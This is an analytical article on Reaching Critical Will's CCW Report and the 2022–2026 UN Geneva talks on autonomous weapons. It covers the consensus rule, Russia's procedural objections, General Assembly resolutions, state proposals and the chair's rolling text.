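# Reaching Critical Will's CCW Report on the UN autonomous weapons talks, 2022 to 2026

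## The CCW Report and the talks it follows

The CCW Report is a newsletter about the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapon systems, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). WILPF has been active since 1915 and its aims include world disarmament, according to *Peace & Freedom* (2017), the magazine of its US section.

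The newsletter is named after the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments hold the talks. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly under this treaty. From 2022, the CCW Report argued that a few military powers were using the treaty's consensus rule as a veto, and that the other states should negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons elsewhere.

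Reaching Critical Will does similar work in other forums, including the talks on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons listed in the calendar on its *Disarmament Fora* page. In each, it monitors and reports on the meetings and archives statements and documents. Its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* preserves successive drafts of the text under discussion, two of them only a day apart, so readers can check claims about changes in wording against the drafts.

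Its main authors in these years are Ray Acheson, Laura Varella and Allison Pytlak. Varella, a human rights lawyer by training, now coordinates Reaching Critical Will. The editions vary a lot in form. *Autonomous weapons in a time of war* (Acheson, 2022) is an editorial published on the eve of a session, and it is entirely argument. Other editions go through a meeting theme by theme and list the states that took each position. A third kind summarises an informal consultation, usually an online meeting that the chair holds between sessions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) summarises the meeting of 28 January 2026, going through the chair's changes to the draft section by section and then the reactions to them.

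The CCW Report has one volume a year, from Vol. 10 in 2022 to Vol. 14 in 2026. Editions have become less frequent. Reaching Critical Will lists ten between March and July 2022, including one for every day of the July session, and three for 2024.

### How the convention takes decisions

The CCW opened for signature in 1981, and by November 2026 it had been joined by 128 states, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties. The convention itself contains general provisions, and its attached protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Each state chooses which protocols to accept. Singapore, for example, announced in November 2023 that it had joined the convention and Protocols I, III and IV.

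Within the CCW, a treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth protocol. Eleven states submitted a "Draft Protocol VI" in 2022. Such a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

The parties take decisions by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no party objects. A state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it, even if the objector does not intend to join the protocol in question. The CCW Report complains about this rule more than any other feature of the CCW. The rule also applies to small matters such as appointing chairs, which the parties usually do through a "written silence procedure", in which a nomination stands unless someone objects in writing before a deadline.

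A proposal has to get through at least two of three bodies. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. It is open to every party rather than limited to a small panel of specialists, as its name might suggest, and 73 parties took part in 2022. The GGE cannot adopt a protocol or renew its own mandate. It adopts a report by consensus and sends it either to the Meeting of High Contracting Parties, which takes place every year and can set the GGE's mandate and meeting days, or to the Review Conference, a larger meeting that the parties normally hold every five years.

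For example, the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), which the GGE adopted on 29 July, recommended that the group continue its work and "intensify the consideration of proposals". The yearly meeting of 16–18 November 2022 adopted that wording, and the GGE met again the following March. At their November 2023 meeting, the parties changed this procedure. The new mandate, set out in the United Nations' *Final report* (2023) on that meeting, required the GGE to report straight to the Seventh Review Conference, while its chair would only update the yearly meetings in between.

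That left the yearly meetings with little to do on the subject beyond fixing dates. The meeting on 12 November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). It also left the decision about the next step to the Review Conference alone. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024, told delegates in 2026 that he would put no recommendations about the next step in the group's report, "leaving it to the review conference to determine the way forward" (United Nations transcript).

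One clause of the convention works by majority. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views. If a majority agrees, a negotiating conference follows, open to non-parties as well. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign for a treaty, puts that majority at 65 or more parties. The majority rule covers only the decision to hold the conference, not how the conference would adopt a text.

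### The meetings and their chairs

The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts, and the Fifth Review Conference created the GGE in 2016. Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, could agree only on ten more days of discussion for 2022. According to Acheson, most states had wanted several weeks of negotiations.

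| Meeting | Dates | Chair | CCW Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE | 7–11 March 2022 | Flávio Soares Damico (Brazil) | Vol. 10, Nos. 1–2 |
| GGE | 25–29 July 2022 | Damico | Vol. 10, Nos. 6–10 |
| GGE | 6–10 March 2023 | Damico | Vol. 11, No. 2 |
| GGE | 15–19 May 2023 | Damico | Vol. 11, No. 3 |
| Meeting of High Contracting Parties | 15–17 November 2023 | Federico Villegas (Argentina) | Vol. 11, No. 4 |
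| GGE | 4–8 March 2024 | Robert in den Bosch (Netherlands) | Vol. 12, No. 1 |
| GGE | 26–30 August 2024 | In den Bosch | Vol. 12, No. 3 |
| GGE | 3–7 March 2025 | In den Bosch | Vol. 13, No. 2 |
| GGE | 1–5 September 2025 | In den Bosch | Website article, 11 September 2025 |
| Meeting of High Contracting Parties | 12 November 2025 | Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero (Uganda) | Vol. 13, No. 5 |
| GGE | 2–6 March 2026 | In den Bosch | Vol. 14, No. 2 |
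| GGE | 31 August–4 September 2026 | In den Bosch | – |
| Seventh Review Conference | 16–21 November 2026 | Julien Thöni (Switzerland) | – |

Several of the remaining editions cover informal consultations. For example, *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (Varella, 2023) describes the one held online on 20 February 2023. Yearly meetings also took place in November 2022 and November 2024.

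Damico chaired the GGE in 2023, and in den Bosch took over in 2024. Villegas presided over the yearly meeting of November 2023, where the parties agreed on the GGE's new mandate, but he never chaired the GGE.

The regional groups of states are supposed to take turns filling these posts, but they have been reluctant to do so. The Non-Aligned Movement gave up its turn for the 2023 annual meeting, and the Western group then nominated Villegas, an Argentine. The 2023 mandate reserved the chair of the GGE for an Eastern European, but a Dutch ambassador became chair. The Eastern Europeans also passed up the presidency of the 2026 Review Conference. Varella thought this unsurprising, given how often procedural disputes had taken up the time of earlier meetings.

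### How reliable the newsletter is

The CCW Report is written by participants in the talks. The official attendance list for 2022 includes WILPF among the member organisations of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which lobbies delegates for a treaty. Acheson took sides openly in the March 2022 editorial, writing that the "weaponised states have had their turn" and accusing a handful of governments of treating the world as "their personal chessboard". The newsletter is therefore a poor source for a sympathetic account of the Russian or American case.

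The CCW Report is often better than the official record, however, at showing who said what. The United Nations report on the yearly meeting of November 2023 states that the parties could not confirm the rules of procedure because "no consensus on this matter was reached", but it does not name the party that objected. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) names Russia, explains that it objected to the participation of observers (non-party states, the Red Cross, campaign groups and others), and lists 22 states that spoke in favour of the established practice. The list includes the United States, which a report that distorted facts to suit its criticisms would probably have left out, and the United Kingdom. The official GGE report of 2022 has a similar gap. It lists the options that delegations discussed, from a binding treaty to no new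 law at all, without linking any of them to a country, so a reader has to work out the positions from the annexed list of working papers.

The two records are consistent where they overlap. Varella and Acheson quote the 2023 mandate's passage on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" word for word. The errors that turn up are clerical. For example, Reaching Critical Will's website dates the first edition of the 2025 volume to February 2024.

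The newsletter's inferences deserve more caution than its lists. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reported that support for moving to negotiations on the basis of the chair's draft grew from over 40 states to over 70 during the March 2026 session, and concluded that "most states are ready to take the next step". "Most" is fair, since 70 is slightly more than half of the convention's 128 parties, though a count of supporters can include states outside the convention. The majority is still smaller than phrases like "overwhelming support", which recur in the newsletter, suggest.

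A more serious limit is that the authors could not follow all of the talks. States can switch a meeting to informal mode, which can mean no webcast, no official record and no right for observers to attend. In March 2022 the GGE met informally for the last three of its five days. The webcast was reportedly off, so anyone writing from outside the room would have had to rely on second-hand accounts. In November 2023 the chair could not settle the dispute over observers, so the whole meeting took place in informal mode. On the last day observers had to leave while the parties discussed the draft report. Varella and Acheson say that their account does not cover that discussion, in which the main issue at stake was the GGE's new mandate.

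They nevertheless judge the result, writing that the mandate's "heavily caveated words" "are designed to give an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". They may be right, and the wording does leave open whether any instrument would be binding, but the drafters had shut both of them out, and this is a claim about what the drafters intended. In March 2026 delegations again excluded civil society, though on a smaller scale, from informal consultations on two evenings of the session. Bargaining tends to happen in such meetings, so the newsletter is strongest on the positions that states declare in open session and weakest on what they traded to reach a text.

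The CCW Report's summaries of consultations can leave speakers unnamed. The January 2026 edition attributes objections to "a few participants" or "one delegation", so readers cannot tell whether a military power or a campaign group raised them. The consultation it covers was for observers, so it is a poor guide to what the parties themselves would accept.

Readers can now also check reports of formal sessions against the transcripts that the United Nations puts online. The transcripts are rough (United Nations (2026) misnames the GGE's chair as "Robert van den Bos"), but they give a speaker's own words at length, which the newsletter seldom has room for.

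The latest edition found by early December 2026 is Vol. 14, No. 2, of 11 March, in which Varella covers the GGE session of 2–6 March. Together with the January edition, it covers one consultation and one formal session in 2026. Reaching Critical Will also planned to cover the second GGE session, the preparatory committee of early September and the Review Conference, according to its *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* page. Later editions may exist, since the newsletter also goes out by email and the programme told subscribers that it was having trouble uploading material to its website, in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026), a sister publication on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

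The evidence for the decisive months therefore comes from other sources. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the GGE's final session, which ran into the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch belongs to the same campaign as WILPF and wants the same treaty. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an agency report in The New Indian Express, covers the Review Conference and quotes its president and disappointed campaigners.

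## Whether the consensus rule makes the CCW the wrong place for a treaty

Reaching Critical Will repeatedly made much the same case for leaving the CCW in its 2022 and 2023 editions. It argued that most states want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but one state can block them because the CCW treats consensus as unanimity. It also argued that the states developing the weapons gain from every year of delay, and that governments and campaigners won earlier bans by working in other forums. It concluded that the states that want a treaty should negotiate one elsewhere without waiting for the others.

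There is clearly a majority for a treaty, but it is less clear whether a majority favours negotiating it outside the CCW. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, quotes Stop Killer Robots' count of 70 CCW parties in favour of negotiating a binding instrument. The campaign's figure rose to over 90 states in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) and to 130 countries in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The convention has only 128 parties, so the last figure must include states outside it, and some of the growth may come from a wider count. In November 2024, the African Group, the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement all supported a binding instrument under the convention, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

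A party that objects under the consensus rule is using the rule as it stands, but by Acheson's account, the sort of thing that parties object to has changed. *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (2022) describes a convention whose members once negotiated protocols and now argue for hours about whether to include a document number. Some governments share Acheson's complaint. Sixteen of them, including Germany and Brazil, condemned the abuse of consensus in a joint statement at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin's account of the 2022 talks for SIPRI, explains that they meant Russia but did not name it.

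The claim about motives is the hardest to establish. In *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, Acheson (2023) accuses Russia and the United States of stalling "through different tactics" so that their industries can take the technology "past the point of no return". Both have resisted new law, but a state's interest in the weapons does not predict very well whether it will obstruct. Cuba wants a binding treaty, yet Boulanin names it alongside Russia, and to some extent India, as a critic of most of the 2022 draft report. The United States sided with observers against Russia in July 2022, November 2023 and November 2024.

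### Procedural disputes, 2022 to 2024

The GGE met on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia refused to let it work in formal mode. Russia said it was being discriminated against because Western sanctions prevented some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. It also asked the group to postpone the meeting.

Germany replied that the sanctions were a consequence of an illegal war, that travel was inconvenient but possible, and that Russia had chosen not to send anyone from its capital. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom pointed out that pandemic travel rules had kept it and a few other states away from the Review Conference three months earlier, and that those states had not held up the conference. The British reply seems the most damaging, because the United Kingdom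 accepted that absence is a real handicap but denied that it justifies stopping everyone else. Russia sent a full delegation in July.

After two days, with Russia blocking a formal session, the chair, Damico, turned it into an informal meeting. Stop Killer Robots calculated that the group had spent 20 per cent of its time for the year on whether to adopt the first agenda item. The normal rules do not govern informal meetings, so delegations could still discuss the written proposals in the remaining three days, and according to Boulanin the Russian delegation mostly kept quiet. People outside the room lost the most, because the webcast was off.

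The July session opened in formal mode with a draft text from the chair. By the last evening, the group had cut nearly all of the draft's substance. Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, blames "a tiny handful of states", and Boulanin likewise concludes that the group got its report "at the cost of substantive conclusions". Boulanin's account is only partly independent of the CCW Report, which he cites at several points, but he also draws on UN recordings and an interview with a Chilean diplomat.

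Two side disputes took up time that week, one over the record and the other over civil society's participation. Russia wanted the report to state that nobody had objected to meeting informally in March, and that the only substantive discussions of 2022 had taken place on 25 and 26 July. When the United States suggested explaining why the March meeting had been informal, Russia objected, according to *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (Acheson, 2022). Russia also tried to limit civil society's participation, with India's backing. When the meeting ran late on the final evening, the chair, Damico, had to release the interpreters and change rooms, and Russia argued that the meeting was now informal and closed to campaign groups. Eleven states, including Pakistan and the United States, spoke up for the groups, and Damico let them stay.

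In November 2022 the yearly meeting gave the GGE ten days for 2023. Most parties wanted 20, but Russia wanted ten, and the consensus rule let the lower number prevail. This is perhaps the clearest example of the rule's drawbacks, because the parties only had to agree on a number, with no difficult text to draft. Acheson wrote that the CCW was "turning into a one-state forum".

The May 2023 session went further behind closed doors. On Thursday evening Damico invited a selected group of states to an informal meeting on the report, and informal talks filled all of Friday. He reopened the formal meeting at 5.50 pm, ten minutes before it was due to end. When the talks resumed informally, Russia again asked for civil society and the Red Cross to leave. This time Damico sent them out, over the objections of many states, and the remaining delegations settled the report at about 1 am. Russia had also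 interrupted the European Union several times during the session, and the EU did not get to speak. This account comes from Stop Killer Robots, whose own people were among those sent out.

The chair used discretion to exclude the observers, under pressure from one delegation. The consensus rule did not by itself require this, since the same chair had ruled the opposite way ten months earlier.

Acheson predicted after that session that the annual November meeting would again give the GGE ten days and leave its mandate much as it was, adding that "the script writes itself". Acheson was right about the days but too pessimistic about the mandate, since the parties told the GGE to draft elements of an instrument. The parties had lost the first of their three days to Russia's objection that observers should speak only in informal mode. Varella and Acheson report that some of the bargaining ran so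 late that the UN's energy-saving system turned off the lights.

The first day of the annual meeting went the same way a year later. Russia put its conditions in writing, worded much like a rule. Under these conditions, non-governmental bodies could attend the official plenary meetings and submit papers. Each could speak once, informally, after the parties had finished with every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that the chapter of the rules on observers was very vague and that observers had politicised their statements in the past.

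Austria answered both points. It said the parties could already raise a point of order against a politicised statement, so Russia was casting "a very wide safety net" over a narrow problem. It also said the chapter clearly provided for observers to take an active part, and that the Red Cross and campaign groups had helped create the convention. Germany said the meeting was supposed to confirm the existing rules, and doubted that a yearly meeting could reinterpret them in a way that came close to an amendment. The parties could not agree, and the chair proposed continuing informally without a webcast.

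Russia's worry about political statements is not absurd, but its remedy, restricting campaign groups, would have left most of them in place, because the parties make them too. At that meeting, 46 states accused Russia of breaking its obligations in Ukraine, and the Arab Group condemned Israel's attacks in Gaza and Lebanon.

These episodes support a narrower charge than the one Reaching Critical Will usually makes. Russia used procedure to take up meeting time, limit transparency and reduce the number of working days, and India and Cuba sometimes helped. There is much less evidence that the United States or the other military powers did the same, whatever they thought of a treaty. Acheson suspects that they "benefit from a stalemate", which is plausible but hard to test as long as Russia objects before they need to.

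### The case for staying

The main reason to accept the consensus rule's drawbacks is the CCW's membership. In November 2024 fourteen states, including China, France, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate forum. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if the states that build autonomous weapons stay out, its strict rules may cover only states that were never going to make such weapons. A weaker text that the large militaries helped to write, and that their commanders will apply, could well protect more civilians.

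Not every state that supports the forum does so to oppose a treaty. Argentina, one of the fourteen, had co-sponsored a draft protocol two years before.

A CCW protocol would also bind only the states that chose to accept it, which weakens this case. Russia can spend ten years watering down a text and then decline to join. In November 2024 it said that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no adapting, and a state that believes this has no reason to accept a protocol, however long the talks last. The CCW offers a chance to persuade the military powers, which is worth something, but less than the phrase "all major stakeholders" suggests.

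At the same meeting, Brazil accepted that the presence of all the major players was an advantage of the GGE, but called it "not an absolute value" and said it should not excuse "indefinite delays". Switzerland had made a similar argument in March 2022, when it told the GGE on behalf of 23 states that the CCW had to produce a substantive outcome "to remain a viable forum". Neither statement gave a date after which the forum would stop being viable, and these states stayed in it. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate "within the CCW", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records.

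The majority route under Article 8 offers states a way to avoid the veto without leaving the CCW. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, one more than that route requires. But a government can call a text a good basis for negotiations and still refuse to force a conference on Russia and the United States, and a margin of one or two would disappear if a few governments changed their minds. By then the campaign called the choice of forum "less important than starting the process itself".

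### Landmines and cluster munitions

Acheson answers the argument about participation by arguing that most disarmament law began with governments concerned about humanitarian harm, which worked with campaigners and the Red Cross and did not need the weapons' producers. The bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) came from independent processes, and the arms trade treaty and the nuclear ban came from the UN General Assembly. Acheson adds that the new law then affected how weapons were developed, held and used.

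The first half of the reply is right that states can make a weapons treaty without the main military powers, and they have done so more than once. The second half matters more here, because the case for staying in the CCW depends on what happens to the states that do not join. Russia, the United States, China and India have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty.

Russia's conduct hardly supports the analogy. Acheson noted in March 2022 that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine. In November 2024 the European Union condemned Russia's use of landmines and cluster munitions, while Russia told the CCW that many states needed landmines for their national security. The Red Cross warned the same meeting that civilian casualties from mines had risen sharply in recent years.

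The American record is more mixed. In 2014 the United States barred its forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. It dropped that limit in 2020 and restored it in 2022. It began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines there in November 2024. The stigma attached to these weapons probably affected American policy, but the effect was reversible and gave way when a war made the weapons useful. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all members of the landmine treaty, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave it.

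So the two treaties had far more effect on the states that joined, many of which destroyed large stockpiles, than on those that did not. A treaty like that might still be worth having for autonomous weapons. Kmentt (2026), Austria's ambassador in Geneva and one of the architects of the nuclear ban, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* that only a few countries are developing the technology but that it will be fairly cheap and spread easily. If he is right about prices, most of the states that end up with these weapons will be buyers, and a treaty among potential buyers could shrink the market even if no producer signed. But shaming states outside the treaty could be harder than it was with mines, which an inspector can recognise, because autonomy may be a software setting on a drone that looks like any other.

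### The General Assembly

The CCW Report names the UN General Assembly more often than any other alternative. Every member has a vote there, and none has a veto. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

Austria took the lead in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where in October 2022 it delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons for 70 states, including the United States. The states said their immediate aim was not to start a process outside the CCW. The committee approved the first resolution on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) shows that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted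 against, and that China, Iran, Israel and North Korea were among the states that abstained. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. In their replies, many governments said they were frustrated with the GGE's lack of progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

The full Assembly passed the 2023 resolution with 152 votes in favour. On 2 December 2024 it adopted the next one by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) called a record vote. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the UN press service. The First Committee had approved it a month earlier by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024)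 reported.

This second resolution set up informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. That was more than the 73 parties that took part in the GGE in 2022, though only about half of the UN's members. Ireland had wanted the consultations because the GGE concentrates on the law of armed conflict. Kmentt says that focus leaves out peace and security, the spread of the weapons, human rights law and international criminal law.

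The third resolution was more modest. It called on the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" rather than ordering another round of consultations. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly on 1 December by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text once again did not reflect the majority's wish to launch treaty negotiations urgently. In 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

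The first three resolutions produced a report and one round of consultations, but no negotiations. The consensus rule cannot explain this, because the General Assembly does not need consensus. The 130 countries that say they want a treaty could easily have won a vote on a negotiating mandate, but they did not put one to a vote. Stop Killer Robots blamed a few states, most of them with an interest in developing the weapons, for making the 2024 text less ambitious. But those states could only vote and try to persuade others, so the sponsors must have preferred a large majority for a mild text to a smaller one for a strong text.

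Kmentt more or less confirms this. He says that the resolutions "democratize" the discussion, since many states are outside the CCW or cannot afford to follow it in Geneva, and that they put pressure on the GGE to deliver. He also says Austria hoped that the GGE's text would lead to negotiations and that states would decide on them at the Review Conference. Austria was therefore using the resolutions in New York to advance the Geneva talks, while Reaching Critical Will wanted a process in New York to replace them.

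Moving the talks out of the CCW would not end every problem the CCW Report complains about. Acheson noted at the time that Russia and others were objecting to dozens of non-governmental organisations at the UN's cyber security talks in New York in the same week as the July 2022 dispute in Geneva.

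## What states want the rules to say, and how the rolling text changed

States started far apart on what the rules should say, and a different forum would not settle that question. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) goes through most of the proposals before the GGE in July 2022.

### From no new law to a new protocol

Russia takes the simplest position, which is that existing international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, is enough. It does not think autonomy makes a weapon so unusual that it needs its own rules. The best argument for this view is that IHL regulates what attackers do. Deliberately attacking civilians is a crime whether the attacker uses a rifle or an autonomous weapon, so a special rule for autonomous weapons may do nothing except put the armies that obey it at a disadvantage.

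Russia also says autonomy has benefits, as do Japan and the United States. Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, reports that in March 2023 Japan argued that faster data processing would help forces distinguish military targets from civilians, and that the United States also expected better compliance with IHL. Acheson replies that weapons "do not save lives", and Cuba told the GGE that "there are no good weapons". Neither reply really answers the argument, because one weapon can kill fewer bystanders than another. Whether autonomy has that effect is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the weapon and where it is used.

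The United States and its partners proposed voluntary principles and good practices. They pointed out that IHL has often developed through non-binding texts, such as the Montreux Document on private military companies. Canada supported the proposal and added that states could still negotiate a treaty later, once they had agreed on definitions. The United Kingdom proposed a manual on how IHL applies to these weapons. Switzerland complained that the American principles seemed to "float in space", and accepted voluntary measures only as a supplement to binding rules.

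Most states in the GGE preferred a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They disagreed about which weapons to prohibit. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden would outlaw lethal systems operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". They would allow all other autonomous weapons only with appropriate human control and measures to reduce risk.

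China would ban a system only if it is lethal, acts without human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and evolves. The largely Latin American group of states behind the draft protocol, for which the Philippines spoke, wanted a binding treaty to set out which systems are banned, and said the GGE had enough material to start negotiating one. Chile and Mexico also wanted binding rules, which they said should cover a weapon's whole life and include ethics and human rights.

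Acheson mainly objects that the French position would ban only weapons nobody would build. Someone always develops, deploys or launches a weapon, so hardly any weapon is completely outside human control. Acheson quotes the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36, which called this a "fantastical and unhelpful basis for boundary definition".

The same objection applies more strongly to China's list. When Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality would leave non-lethal weapons outside the ban, China answered that the five features must be taken together. This makes the problem worse, because a weapon that lacks any one of the features escapes the ban. A manufacturer could avoid it by fitting an off switch, which any commander would want anyway.

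A better defence for France is that a ban on weapons that do not yet exist can be worthwhile. The CCW banned blinding lasers before armies had used them in war, but those lasers were feasible and some armies were developing them. The European proposal therefore depends on its second tier, the duty to keep the remaining weapons under appropriate human control.

### One munition under each proposal

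Some of these proposals would prohibit little, as the example of a loitering munition shows. This is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes one, the Israeli-made Harpy, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Its operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a match. Suppose the operators of a similar munition can also recall it until shortly before impact.

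Russia would leave this munition to existing law. In March 2023 it said that a prohibition would need clear evidence that a weapon could never comply with IHL. An attack on an isolated radar could easily comply. The American and British proposals would give the operators guidance but no new obligation. The seven European states would regulate the munition rather than prohibit it, because people chose the search area and answer to a commander.

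China would class the weapon as acceptable because its operators can stop it. China would still class it as acceptable without the recall link, because its fixed library of radars does not evolve and it does not kill indiscriminately.

Many supporters of a treaty want to prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control. Whether they would prohibit this munition would depend on such things as whether anyone is monitoring it and has time to recall it. If the library held images of people instead of radar signals, Stop Killer Robots would want the weapon banned outright. The other proposals would treat it much like the radar version.

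### Whether existing law is enough

In March 2023, Israel argued against new rules by saying that IHL does not require human control, because it does not prescribe how states should comply with its rules. Mexico and Chile replied that if this settled the matter, there would be no reason to have the CCW. Their reply is a good one, since the CCW exists to add specific rules on weapons that IHL already covers in general terms.

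Palestine argued that IHL does not spell out conditions such as predictability because its drafters did not have to deal with autonomous weapons. Pakistan made a similar point in March 2026, according to Varella, arguing that safeguards should be judged by whether they address present-day problems, not by whether their wording already appears in IHL.

Lawyers disagree about an existing rule, and this supports the case for clarification. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that when users activate an autonomous weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful.

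Sari thinks this is impossible. Operators may know that enemy radars are lawful targets, but at launch they cannot verify that a signal the munition has not yet detected comes from one, so the machine has to do it. If humans had to make every legal determination, Sari argues, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law.

A commander checking who must verify the target will therefore find two different answers in the same article. Even if IHL applies in full, as Russia says, that commander may still lack clear instructions. This does not prove that states need a detailed treaty, and Sari himself would rather leave "human control" undefined than define it badly.

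The GGE's report of May 2023 did little to help. Its main conclusion was that autonomous weapons "must not be used if they are incapable of being used" in compliance with IHL. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) rightly calls this circular, because it prohibits unlawful weapons without helping anyone to recognise one. Russia could therefore accept it without changing its position.

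The same report said that states should, "where necessary", limit a weapon's targets, duration, geographical scope and scale of operation. Article 36 dismissed these limits as scraps, but they later became part of the draft rules on human control.

### How the rolling text worked

From August 2024 the GGE worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised between and during sessions. In the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the GGE's earlier work. Delegations proposed changes, and he looked for wording that nobody would block.

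For most of this period the text had five parts, called boxes, which let delegations work on one problem at a time. Box I described the weapons, Box II restated existing law, and Box III contained prohibitions and measures for human control. Box IV covered precautions such as testing and legal reviews, and Box V covered responsibility.

Agreement on any passage was provisional. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could let a sentence pass and withdraw its agreement later if it disliked another part of the package. This made early compromises less risky, but a passage with wide support could still disappear in the last week.

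In den Bosch removed the boxes in June 2026 and put the text into a draft final report on 7 July. He circulated further suggestions on 11 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. On 31 August, the first day of the final session, he offered another version of the paragraph defining the weapons. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists this version among the session's documents.

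### The characterisation

Delegations call their working definition of autonomous weapons a "characterisation". In August 2024 the GGE discussed four versions of it in one week. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) argues that each was weaker than the last. Panama complained that the fourth included language never discussed in plenary and omitted references to "nominal human input" and "human intervention" that most delegations in the room supported. Without the reference to nominal input, a state might take a weapon outside the definition by adding a soldier who presses a button but decides nothing. The ICRC regretted that most delegations did not get to see exactly how the text was produced.

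China, Russia, Türkiye and the United States had called the characterisation essential for progress. Acheson had warned the year before that some states were deliberately prolonging the search for definitions. The August session fits that suspicion, but a state that might accept a ban also has good reason to ask what it covers.

Delegations also argued about the word "lethal". Israel wanted to keep it because including non-lethal force could draw the talks into law enforcement, which it considered outside the CCW's mandate. Austria replied that these systems would be used in all kinds of contexts. The December 2025 version kept the word but removed much of its effect by stating that a system could still qualify if it only injured people or damaged objects.

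The verbs in the definition caused more trouble. The November 2024 version covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention, according to Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*. The chair removed "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, when the text required a system to be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target. Adding a verb can narrow the definition, because a weapon might fall outside it if a person performs any one of the tasks. Acheson reports that some observers raised this concern in January 2026. The December version included a provision intended to address it, under which a system still meets the definition when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

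Article 36 had also worried that "an integrated combination" of weapon and technology could mean a single physical unit, which would exclude systems whose sensors, software and weapons are in different places. The December version changed the wording to "functionally integrated", which largely solves the problem.

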